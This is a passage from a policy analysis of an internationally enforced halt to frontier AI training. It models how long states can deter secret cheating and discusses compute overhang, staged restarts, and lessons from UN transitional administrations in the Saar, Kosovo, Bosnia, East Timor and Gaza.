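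m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring that produces *m* findings per month reduces the agreement's value to each country by 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. This maximum equals the minimum needed to deter cheating when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterring cheating would take more monitoring than either country would accept.

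| Month of the halt | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two countries can sustain cooperation while the value in the last column stays above 1.0, the value of a race. It falls to 1.0 at month 18.9. Even before then, both countries might still choose to race.

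Deterrence in this sense is also a much weaker standard than safety. At the start of the halt, the cheapest monitoring sufficient for deterrence would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. Even if both countries spent on inspections everything they gained from cooperating, a secret project would still succeed about half the time. Those odds may be enough to deter a government that weighs costs and benefits as Gan assumes, but a government that feared human extinction would be unlikely to accept them.

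### What moves the date

Gan repeats the calculation with different assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
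| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower's time to respond to a secret advance by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the agreement more valuable to each country. Gan assumes that this research would cut the risk of a catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. Each country would then give up more to protect the agreement, so a response window of 5.44 months would be enough.

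Halving the cost of monitoring is enough by itself to reach month 31.8, although the abstract mentions cheaper monitoring together with matched safety research. Only about four months of the 36-month halt would then remain, too few for a secret project to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. The game no longer applies after that point, so adding matched safety research would not move the date any further.

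### How far to trust the numbers

These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a post its researchers wrote after "the better part of a week" of brainstorming. They estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead and that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

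The results also depend heavily on the level of danger. When Gan uses the risks his model produces from AI Futures Project's scenario instead of his assumed ones, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower win than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. Cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth less and ends almost immediately.

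Another questionable assumption is that the follower wins as soon as it passes the frozen leader. In the same model, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, about four months after restarting. For the follower to win, its temporary lead would have to be useful in itself, perhaps for a military attack.

Some of the model's simplifications make a halt look too fragile. In the model, the follower secretly runs its entire normal research programme, which would be hard to hide. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of that plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. Such a project would need longer to catch up. The model also freezes the gap during an honest halt, which makes a halt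 look too durable, because a real follower could spend that time studying the leader's methods and start its secret project better prepared.

I would trust the model most on its finding that a halt becomes harder to protect as chips accumulate, even if nobody has cheated yet. In the table above, a six-month halt fits every row where cooperation can start at all, but a 12-month halt fails in several of them.

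### Could a halt last five years?

Finke's recommended agreement and the pause in Plan A would both last five years, far longer than Gan's main example allows. The growth of computing power explains much of the difference. If computing power doubled every six months for five years, it would increase about a thousandfold. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues that such growth would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, and that investors are too unsure of the returns to pay for it. A halt would also give companies less reason to buy chips, though they would still need some to serve customers.

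Slower growth would make a large difference. Gan gives a formula for two countries with equal capability and computing power:

d = (1/γ) × ln[(e^(γΔ) − 1) / (e^(γw) − 1)]

Here *d* is the last month in which cooperation is supportable, γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity (half that of computing power), Δ is the lead that would be decisive, and *w* is the critical window of 6.89 months. The first row below is Gan's result for a decisive lead of 12 months. The others apply his formula to slower growth:

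| Computing power doubles every | Growth per year | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | 12 |
| 12 months | 100% | 22 |
| 18 months | 59% | 31 |
| 36 months | 26% | 60 |

A five-year agreement could hold between equally matched countries if computing power grew by about a quarter each year. At Gan's original growth rate, it could hold only if monitoring cost about a thirteenth of what he assumes, and by the end each country would have about 16 days to detect a secret project and respond.

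Finke instead relies on reputation. In Gan's terms, a reputational penalty of 0.7 would make successful cheating worth no more than cooperating, and the agreement would need no inspectors. Finke notes that reputation matters most if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A country that had won a decisive lead might not care much about its reputation.

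If the leader in Gan's model also had to wait out Finke's four-month notice period before responding to a secret project, Gan's catch-up times suggest that cooperation would be supportable only until about the fourth month. An agreement should therefore let members respond to a proven violation much faster than they could leave for other reasons.

Plan A would start its five-year pause in 2035 with much more capable AI. Gan's model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and assumes that AI at the level of top experts speeds up research tenfold with the same number of chips. The response window could then be much shorter than 12 months. Plan A limits growth in computing power to between 26% and 100% a year from 2034, according to figures quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, but it depends mainly on the threat that each side could destroy the other's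 data centres.

Five years is not a firm limit in Plan A either. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not learned to make AI pursue what people intend. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate by a co-author's colleague that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year and 29% over five years.

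### Better algorithms under a compute limit

Algorithms would keep improving under a limit on computing power, but the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume might be too high for a long halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important past improvements work better at larger scales, so developers need ever more computing power to benefit from them fully. If so, a fixed limit would weaken more slowly than Scher and colleagues expect, and a secret project with few chips would gain less from new methods than a large company.

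The evidence is indirect, however. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, estimates progress by finding later models that match an earlier one's capability with less computation. Companies built those models while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so they could test ideas at ever larger scales. Nobody knows how much progress researchers would make if that growth stopped for several years.

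### The rush when a halt ends

Even if everybody obeys a halt, its end could be dangerous. All the chips companies bought during the halt would suddenly be available for training. The AI Futures Project calls this build-up "dry tinder", because it could make progress after the halt much faster than it would otherwise have been.

Under Plan A, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that if the agreement broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the same explosion might take less than a day.

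A short halt would create a much smaller problem. By the same rule, if computing power doubled during a six-month halt, later progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. If it quadrupled during a one-year halt, later progress would be about 2.6 times as fast.

Companies that expected a halt to expire would also have time to prepare for a larger training effort afterwards, as Finke points out. Even if a rule required them to use all their computing power to serve customers, a company could have a customer generate training data with its existing models, then buy the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

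It is uncertain how sudden the jump would be. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post that looked for similar jumps in history, found that they were uncommon. Land speed records partly fit the pattern, and perhaps the US Navy between the world wars did too, but the other great powers' navies did not. This is some reason to doubt the most extreme predictions, although few technologies have had one of their main inputs multiply while people were forbidden to use it. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that a company that resumed larger training runs would end up somewhere between returning to its old rate of progress and catching up to where it would have been without the halt.

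### Limiting chips and restarting in stages

The simplest way to reduce the rush is to limit the number of new chips. Forethought proposes that we stop building data centres and chip factories, then allow AI to improve slowly through better software. This would be easier to reverse than Plan A's approach, because a government can permit more chips later but would struggle to persuade companies to destroy expensive chips they already had.

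Plan A allows more chips because adding computing power may be a safer way to improve AI than developing new algorithms. With plenty of computing power, developers could use less efficient models whose reasoning people can read. New algorithms are also easier to steal than data centres. These reasons matter for a ten-year agreement, but an interim authority would probably not want AI to become more capable by either route in its first six months. It could therefore limit new chips without deciding which route is safer.

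Plan A's remedy is to build new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could easily attack them. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its own data centres as it left and return to a smaller agreed stock of chips. Forethought doubts that governments would carry this out, since they would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new AI-driven economy. An emergency authority could not use this method anyway, because the data centres would take years to build.

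A staged restart is more practical. If computing power had quadrupled during a one-year halt, the authority could at first let developers train with a quarter of their usual share of chips, which would give them about as much computing power as they used before the halt. It could then raise the share every few months if tests found no serious problems. Gan also suggests setting an earlier restart date or requiring inspectors to detect violations faster as the halt goes on.

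### The cost of waiting

Every month of a halt also delays the benefits of better AI. Finke cites this as one reason most proposals for limiting AI expect the limits to end eventually. Critics who want faster development also reject the claim that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

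The cost depends heavily on what the halt permits. Under Plan A, the economy would still roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That prediction assumes AI far more capable than today's, so it is weak evidence about the cost of a halt in 2027. If people could keep using existing models after an incident, they would lose only the improvements that new models would have brought. Taking existing models offline too would be much more expensive.

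How much a country loses by pausing also affects how long an agreement can survive. Gan assumes that a country loses 0.2 by pausing but spends 0.8 on racing. If the loss from pausing were 0.3, cooperation could last only until about month 12 under his equations, instead of month 18.9. If it were 0.5, cooperation could not start. A government that expected large economic gains from the next generation of models would therefore be a poor candidate for a long halt, even if it took the risks seriously.

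The first year of a halt may bring most of the benefit. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 80% in a full-speed race, 27% after a 12-month mutual pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. But these figures assume that once one country reaches the most advanced stage, the danger from the other country's AI ends too. If the other country continues and can still cause a catastrophe, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

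A halt could make matters worse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that governments might use up their political support and their technological lead on a pause that produced little useful safety research, then restart with more chips than before. The post offers a personal guess that the chance of a great future is 20% without a slowdown, 50% with a simple ten-year limit on computing power, and 95% if governments carried out Plan A well. The 95% figure seems very optimistic, but the gap between it and the 50% figure rests on the reasonable point that safety researchers may need powerful models and large amounts of computing power during a halt. An interim authority that shut down every large data centre would also stop their work.

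## Lessons from international administrations of territory

An interim AI authority would have precedents in the international bodies that have governed territories under temporary mandates since 1920. Some left on schedule, while others remain in place decades later.

In a transitional administration, an international body temporarily governs a territory. Its officials make decisions that a national government would normally make, whereas peacekeepers usually only support a local government or keep two armies apart. In Kosovo and East Timor, UN officials passed laws, ran the police and appointed judges. Bosnia has its own parliaments and ministers, but an international official can overrule them.

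| Territory | Source of power | Start | Planned end | Actual end | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saar | Treaty of Versailles | 1920 | Vote after 15 years | 1 March 1935 | Council of the League of Nations |
| West New Guinea | Dutch–Indonesian agreement, approved by the UN General Assembly | 1 October 1962 | Any time from 1 May 1963 | 1 May 1963 | UN Secretary-General |
| Eastern Slavonia | Agreement between Croatia and local Serbs, then Security Council resolution 1037 | 15 January 1996 | After 12 months, or up to 24 if either side asked | 15 January 1998 | Security Council |
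| East Timor | Security Council resolution 1272 | 25 October 1999 | 31 January 2001, renewable | 20 May 2002 | Security Council |
| Kosovo | Security Council resolution 1244 | 10 June 1999 | None after the first 12 months | Still open | Security Council |
| Bosnia | Dayton peace agreement | 14 December 1995 | None at first, then June 2007, then June 2008, then a list of conditions | Still open | Peace Implementation Council |
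| Gaza | Security Council resolution 2803 | 17 November 2025 | 31 December 2027 | Still open | Security Council, through reports |

An administration's legal basis explains little about how long it lasts. In 1999 the Security Council created the missions in Kosovo and East Timor less than five months apart, both under Chapter VII and with nearly the same powers. The mission in East Timor ended within three years, and the one in Kosovo is still open. East Timor's mandate would lapse unless the Council renewed it, while Kosovo's would continue unless the Council ended it. But the Council extended East Timor's mandate twice without difficulty, so this default did not force the mission to end. Agreement on the outcome mattered more. Indonesia, the East Timorese and the Council had all accepted that an independent state would take over in East Timor, whereas there was no agreement on who would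 eventually govern Kosovo.

### Four administrations that ended

The Saar is a coal-mining region on Germany's border with France. The Treaty of Versailles gave France the region's mines as compensation for French mines that German troops had wrecked. It also put the region under a five-member commission, which governed for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. After 15 years, the inhabitants were to choose between Germany, France and continued League rule. On 13 January 1935, about 91% chose Germany, 9% the League and 0.4% France. The League returned the territory to Germany seven weeks later.

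The Treaty of Versailles set in advance the date of the Saar vote, the options and who could vote. Because the date was fixed, nobody had to certify that the Saar was ready. Only people who had lived there when the treaty was signed could vote, so neither France nor Germany could change the result by moving its citizens in. About 3,300 troops from Britain, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands kept order during the vote.

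But Germany, a new democracy in 1919, was a Nazi dictatorship by 1935, and thousands of its opponents fled the Saar. A fixed end date for international control of AI has the same drawback, because control would end even if the successor had become much more dangerous in the meantime.

When the UN took over West New Guinea, the western half of the island north of Australia, it was already clear that Indonesia would succeed it. The Netherlands had kept the territory when Indonesia became independent, and by 1962 Indonesia was landing troops there. The United States pressed the Dutch to give way. Under an agreement signed that August, the UN took over on 1 October and could transfer the territory to Indonesia at any time from 1 May 1963. It did so on 1 May. The seven months of UN administration mainly spared the Dutch from surrendering the territory directly to their opponent.

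The inhabitants had no part in the agreement, but it promised them a choice about their future by the end of 1969, with all adults eligible to take part. By then Indonesia had governed them for six years. Its officials selected just over 1,000 people to decide for about 800,000, and the group unanimously chose to stay with Indonesia. The UN's representative, Fernando Ortiz Sanz, recorded reservations about the lack of free speech. The General Assembly took note of the result anyway, by 84 votes to none with 30 abstentions. Chakravarthy Narasimhan, a senior UN official at the time, called the process a "whitewash" in 2001, and many Papuans still reject it.

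The UN administered West New Guinea from 1962 to 1963, then made the mistake of handing it to Indonesia before Indonesia had kept its promise to let the inhabitants decide whether to remain under its rule. An AI authority would make the same mistake if it let companies resume training in return for a promise to run safety tests later.

The international administration of Eastern Slavonia, a part of Croatia that borders Serbia, came closest to a model ending. Serb forces had held the region since 1991. In 1995 Croatia's army retook the other main Serb-held areas within days, and Serbia did not intervene. That November the local Serb leaders agreed to return Eastern Slavonia to Croatia after a 12-month transition, which either side could extend once by up to 12 months.

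The UN administrator, the retired American general Jacques Paul Klein, had about 5,000 troops. Serb forces disarmed within 30 days, residents voted in local elections in April 1997, and Croatia took over public services in stages. The mission closed two years after the Council created it, and UN police monitors stayed for another nine months. The deadline was credible because the Serb leaders had nothing to gain by stalling. If the mission had left without a settlement, they would have faced the Croatian army alone. Many Serbs moved away despite guarantees that they could stay.

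The UN administration of East Timor lasted longer than planned. Indonesia had occupied the territory since 1975. In August 1999, 78.5% of voters chose independence by rejecting autonomy within Indonesia. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and destroyed much of the territory. Indonesia's highest legislative body accepted the result in October, and the Security Council created the UN mission within a week. The East Timorese elected an assembly in August 2001 and a president in April 2002. The country became independent that May, nearly 16 months after the mission's mandate was first due to end.

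Four years after the UN's administration of East Timor ended, fighting broke out between parts of the new army and police, and more than 100,000 people fled their homes. The UN sent another mission, which took over policing again and stayed until the end of 2012. An administration can finish its tasks and still leave too early, so it helps if its founders have a way to come back.

### Kosovo

NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia ended in June 1999 as Yugoslav forces withdrew from Kosovo. Most of Kosovo's people were ethnic Albanians who wanted independence. UN Security Council Resolution 1244 reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over the province, promised substantial autonomy, and left its final status to a later political process. It set up the UN mission for an initial 12 months, after which the mission would continue unless the Security Council decided otherwise. This wording suited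 governments that agreed on ending the war but disagreed about what should happen afterwards.

From 2002, the mission followed a policy of "standards before status", which required Kosovo's institutions to improve the rule of law and the treatment of minorities before anyone discussed independence. In March 2004, riots killed 19 people and drove about 4,000 from their homes, most of them Serbs. The policy had delayed talks on Kosovo's status, but the UN did not hold to it after the riots. A UN review in 2005 found uneven progress on the standards but recommended starting the talks anyway because further delay was dangerous.

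In 2007 the UN's envoy, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, recommended that Kosovo become independent under international supervision. Russia opposed this in the Security Council, and Kosovo's assembly declared independence on its own in February 2008. The International Court of Justice advised in 2010 that the declaration had not violated international law and that resolution 1244 was still in force. More than 100 states recognise Kosovo, but Serbia, Russia and China do not.

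Kosovo's own institutions took over most of the UN mission's work long ago, and an EU mission took on parts of policing and justice in 2008. Kosovo is still formally under UN administration because any permanent member could use a reverse veto to keep the mission open. Even so, Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to* reports that by November 2026 Kosovo had agreed to take part in the international force for Gaza.

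### Bosnia

The Dayton agreement of 1995 ended the war in Bosnia and divided the country into two largely self-governing parts, a Bosniak-Croat federation and the Serb-led Republika Srpska. It also created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. At first the High Representative could do little more than coordinate and persuade. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of 55 states and organisations that supervises the office, met in Bonn and accepted that the High Representative could impose laws and dismiss officials who obstructed the peace.

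This was a large expansion of power, made two years into the mandate without a new treaty. High Representatives have since issued more than 900 decisions and removed nearly 200 officials. Some decisions had obvious benefits, such as those introducing a common currency and car number plates that did not reveal which part of the country a driver came from. But Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin argued in 2003 that the office had come to resemble colonial rule and discouraged local politicians from compromising. A politician who knows that an outsider will eventually impose a solution can refuse every concession and avoid the blame.

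In 2006 the supervising states decided to close the office in June 2007, then postponed the closure to June 2008 as relations between Bosnia's parties worsened. In February 2008 they replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions for closure, known as "5+2".

The objectives were:

1. Divide state property between the levels of government.
2. Settle the ownership of military property.
3. Complete the arrangements for Brčko, a district that both sides had claimed.
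4. Put the state's finances on a sustainable footing.
5. Entrench the rule of law.

The first condition was that Bosnia sign an association agreement with the EU, which it did four months later. The second was that the states supervising the office assess the situation positively.

Most of the list has the same defects as a vague safety standard for AI. A signature is easy to verify, but people can argue indefinitely about whether the rule of law is "entrenched". Meeting the conditions also depends on local politicians who disagree about whether the office should close. Those who want it to stay have little reason to settle the remaining disputes, and those who want it closed may hope to get that without making concessions.

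#### Bosnia in 2026

Christian Schmidt resigned as High Representative in June 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. His American deputy, Louis Crishock, became acting head. Crishock's report to the Security Council in October found no progress on the "5+2" conditions, which his office still treats as the framework for its closure, and warned that Republika Srpska was gradually separating from the state in practice. RTV Slon's *Uoči sjednice UN-a* (2026), a Bosnian report, adds that Republika Srpska's government rejects the conditions as illegitimate and wants every law imposed by High Representatives annulled.

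The Council debated the office on 30 October. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, demanded its immediate and unconditional closure. Novosti's *KRAJ OHR "SVIRA" I AMERIKA* reports that China's Fu Cong called the office and its powers special arrangements for a special period and said they should not be made permanent. The Serbian newspaper also counts the United States on their side, though the American representative it quotes, Tammy Bruce, said only that success might mean the High Representative working himself out of a job. 24 Chasa reports that only Russia and China questioned the office's continued existence, and that France wanted a permanent successor to Schmidt soon.

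The timing of the office's closure is more disputed than the closure itself. A Bosnian diplomat told the Republika Srpska broadcaster ATV that the EU did not think it useful to discuss dates and preferred to wait for the "5+2" conditions to be met. Meanwhile, the Council voted unanimously to extend the authorisation of the EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia for another 12 months. The authorisation lapses every year unless the Council renews it.

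Eastern Slavonia's deadline worked better than Bosnia's partly because the administration's founding agreement allowed only one extension. In Bosnia, the states that had set the closing date could move it. An AI mandate could follow Eastern Slavonia's model, with a six-month term and at most, say, two renewals. Governments that wanted more time would have to negotiate a new agreement.

### Who checked the administrators

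An administration that replaces a government can also escape the courts and elections that would normally restrain a government. During a miners' strike in 1923, the Saar's commission threatened people with up to five years in prison for insulting the League or the commission. It withdrew the decree within months after an outcry, and the League's Council questioned all the commissioners in Geneva. The Council had some leverage over the commissioners because it appointed them for only a year at a time.

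In Kosovo, the head of the UN mission made the laws, carried them out and administered the courts, and several times ordered the detention of suspects whom judges had released. The mission gave its own staff legal immunity. It also appointed an independent ombudsperson, who wrote in 2002 that the mission did not respect the rule of law or important human rights standards. He could publish this conclusion but had no power to overturn the mission's decisions.

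A human rights panel began hearing complaints against the mission in 2007, eight years after the mission arrived. The panel's opinions were not binding either. In 2016 it found that the mission had violated the rights of Roma and other displaced families by leaving them for years in camps contaminated with lead, and it recommended an apology and compensation. The UN expressed regret and set up a voluntary trust fund for community projects, but did not compensate the families individually.

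Bosnia had working courts, but they could do little for the officials whom High Representatives dismissed. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in 2005 that dismissals without a fair hearing or an appeal were unacceptable. Bosnia's constitutional court ruled the next year that the people affected had a right to an effective remedy. In March 2007 the High Representative, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, responded with an order that prohibited any domestic body from reviewing his decisions.

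Residents of East Timor had fewer rights against the UN administration than its democratic purpose suggested. In 2000, Jarat Chopra, who had resigned as a senior UN official there, compared the mission's legal position to that of a pre-constitutional monarch. That year, the mission's head, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, responded to local pressure by forming a cabinet in which Timorese held four of the eight posts. This reduced his control and gave the future government some practice.

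Companies would bring similar complaints against an AI authority, especially if its inspectors leaked trade secrets or stopped the wrong training run. They have more money and lawyers than displaced families in Kosovo, but these are of limited use if no court has jurisdiction. The mandate should therefore create a review body that can overturn orders and award compensation. The body should exist from the first day, because adding one later would depend on the cooperation of the administrators it would judge.

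### Gaza's Board of Peace

The newest transitional administration began as part of Donald Trump's plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025), the Board of Peace sets the framework for rebuilding Gaza and coordinates its funding. The Board may also organise aid, arrange the movement of people in and out of the territory, and supervise a committee of Palestinian experts who run daily services. The Board and participating states may deploy an International Stabilization Force, which can use "all necessary measures" to carry out its tasks, including destroying the weapons of armed groups and protecting civilians.

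The authorisation ends on 31 December 2027 unless the Council takes further action, so Russia or China could veto an extension. Both abstained when the Council adopted the resolution by 13 votes to none.

The resolution names the Palestinian Authority, which administers parts of the West Bank, as Gaza's eventual government. But the Authority may take over only after it has "satisfactorily completed" a reform programme and can control Gaza securely and effectively. Nobody is responsible for deciding when it has met these conditions. Guyana's representative objected to preconditions "that are not measurable", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025). China called the text vague about the structure and tasks of both the Board and the force. Gaza is therefore closer to Bosnia than to Eastern Slavonia, because it has a named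 successor but no agreed way to tell when that successor is ready.

The resolution does not specify who should govern next if the Authority has not qualified by the end of 2027. The Board's charter, quoted in The Cipher Brief, lets Trump, as chairman, dissolve the Board whenever he thinks fit. The Board also dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless he renews it by 21 November, which in 2027 is 40 days before the Council's authorisation runs out. If he renewed the Board and the Council did not act, the Board would continue to exist without its UN authority in Gaza.

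The resolution provides little oversight of the Board. It calls for a written report every six months but gives the Council no say in who runs the Board. Legal scholar Janelle Diller argues in *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (The Global, 2026) that the resolution contains too few safeguards to keep the Board within the UN Charter and international law. She also finds it unclear who would be directly liable for harm, though she thinks both the UN and the states acting through the Board could be responsible. Her concerns would apply to any AI mandate that the Council gave to a small group of states or companies.

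#### The first year

The Board's official for Gaza, Nickolay Mladenov, told the Council on 30 November 2026 that the plan had brought home all the hostages, reduced the fighting and increased aid, but that these gains were reversible. On 30 July, Palestinian factions had accepted a plan to give up their weapons, but Israel doubted that Hamas would disarm, and progress stalled again. Of the $17 billion that donors had pledged, the Board had called in about $280 million, less than 2%. Mladenov said the Board requested money only as needed and would start large-scale rebuilding only after verified disarmament.

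Residents have seen little improvement. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that an estimated 1.36 million people, or 65% of Gaza's population, are living in tents and makeshift shelters. Local health authorities had counted 1,679 Palestinians killed since the October 2025 ceasefire. Donors had met only about 40% of the UN's humanitarian appeal by mid-November, according to Mint's *Trump's Board of Peace Warns Gaza Ceasefire Could Collapse*.

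The Board of Peace had still not taken over the government of Gaza a year after the Security Council authorised it to. According to ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza* (2026), Israel had not let the Palestinian committee enter the territory or made the decisions needed to train and deploy a new police force. On 29 November Israel approved a first deployment of the stabilization force, but only to disarm Hamas. The approval did not cover the committee or the police, and The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026) points out that the Board cannot carry out its disarmament plan without them.

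The Board has reported these failures frankly. In its second report, it told Israel and Hamas that neither could use the other's delay as an excuse. But The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace delivers bleak update to Security Council* says the Board had largely avoided criticising Israel in public before the Israeli election of 27 October, because it expected the government to resist pressure during a campaign. An AI authority might be just as reluctant to confront Washington before an American election. Regular reports keep the Council informed, but they do not make a government open a border or a data centre.

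### Where frontier AI differs

The comparison is weakest on who takes over when international control ends. A territory has residents who can vote, form a government and demand that the administrators leave. Frontier AI is a private activity spread across companies and countries. Billions of people would bear the risks of resuming it, but no electorate could hold a vote like the Saar's. Developers and their investors, who have the most to gain, would probably press hardest to end a halt.

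A territory also can't be moved out of an administrator's reach, whereas an AI developer might move its staff and rent chips in another country. Most of these administrations filled a gap left by a war or a departing government, but an AI authority would operate inside powerful states that could obstruct it at any time. Its position in the United States or China would resemble the Board of Peace's position towards Israel more than the UN's in East Timor.

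In one respect, temporarily controlling frontier AI would be easier than administering a territory. UN officials in East Timor had to rebuild courts, schools and a tax system before they could leave. AI companies would keep their staff and most of their business during a halt, so an authority that only stopped certain training runs could leave without building a government.

It would still need a successor for whatever controls the incident had shown to be necessary. There are three plausible candidates:

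| Successor | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The companies, under existing national law | Decide for themselves when and what to train | Nothing need have changed since the accident |
| National regulators, under shared minimum rules | License and inspect large training runs | Some countries would have to pass new laws during the halt |
| A permanent international agency | License and inspect across borders | The United States rejects global control, and negotiations could take years |

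National regulators are the most realistic choice. The governments could write the minimum rules into the interim mandate and use the halt to pass the laws needed to apply them. If a state missed the deadline, inspectors could stay at its largest data centres for a further fixed period while training resumed elsewhere. This would prevent the slowest country from prolonging the halt for everyone, though that country would have to accept the arrangement in advance.

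Naming a successor does not guarantee that an international administration will end. In the four cases where it did end, force, a treaty or a vote had largely settled who would govern, or at least how to choose, so the agreement on a successor may have resulted from that settlement rather than independently causing the exit. Seven cases, chosen because they are well known, are not enough to tell which. If governments cannot agree at the outset on who should regulate AI after a halt, they should take this as a warning that the halt may be hard to end, and keep the first mandate very short.

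Several narrower lessons depend less on the comparison with territory. The authority should choose the people who will judge its success before anyone knows how they will decide, as the Treaty of Versailles did with the Saar's voters. The mandate should also settle which decisions remain valid after it ends. Republika Srpska's demand to annul decades of imposed laws shows how long disputes over this can last. For AI, this would mean settling whether applicants could reapply for a licence the authority had refused, and what would happen to the confidential records its inspectors had collected.

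The founders also need a rule for replacing the head of the authority. According to Kurir's *RUSKI AMBASADOR BRANIO STAVOVE REPUBLIKE SRPSKE*, Russia says that Crishock, the acting High Representative in Bosnia, has no powers because the Dayton agreement does not provide for an acting High Representative and the Security Council has not confirmed him. Even a first appointment can fail. In 1947 the Security Council accepted responsibility for a Free Territory of Trieste, on the border between Italy and Yugoslavia, but its members never agreed on a governor, and the two countries divided the territory in 1954. An AI authority created in an emergency could lose its first weeks to a similar dispute unless the United States and China had already agreed on a director and a deputy.

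## Limits on emergency powers

An interim authority could have a director, a successor and an end date and still abuse its powers or refuse to give them up. The argument that it would do so has three premises:

1. Emergencies concentrate power, because frightened people accept controls that they would normally reject.
2. Whoever holds emergency power also judges whether the emergency is over.
3. No court stands above an international body, so nobody can correct a wrong judgement.

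If all three are true, control lasts for as long as the authority wants it to.

A halt to frontier training would concentrate power. To enforce one, an authority has to know where the chips are, what companies use them for and what researchers are working on. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the United States and China would at first run this system alone. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They think the current trajectory carries more of that risk, and warn that governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. They also argue that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous than a halt. They say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and they consider that risk unacceptable.

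This reply gives a good reason to prefer a halt to an unrestricted race, but not to accept a halt without safeguards. It is also weaker when applied to a six-month halt after a limited accident, because the alternative might be a few orders from national governments rather than a race to superintelligence.

The risk of abuse also depends on which powers the authority holds. An authority that can only forbid training gains no powerful model of its own, so it would be less useful to a would-be dictator than an international project with a monopoly on building advanced AI. The danger grows if the authority can grant exceptions, because a government allowed to continue a military project while everyone else stopped could come out of the halt with a decisive lead.

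An emergency can last for decades when whoever declares it also decides when it ends, as in the United States. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Congress can vote to end such an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did in March 2019 after both houses voted to end his emergency on the Mexican border.

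Courts mostly cannot hear cases against the UN. The International Court of Justice decides cases only between states, and the UN has immunity in national courts. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed nearly 10,000 people. A US appeals court ruled in 2016 that the victims could not sue the UN.

An international authority would rely on national governments to enforce its orders, so it could not abuse its powers for long without the support of its strongest members. The most realistic danger is that the United States and China would use the authority to keep everyone else behind.

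### From Roman dictators to rising majorities

The Roman Republic gave one man emergency power but did not let him declare the emergency. The Senate advised that a dictator was necessary, and one of the two consuls, who normally led the government, chose the dictator. The dictator served for at most six months, and Romans expected him to resign earlier if he finished his task. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an invading army in 458 BC and resigned after about two weeks.

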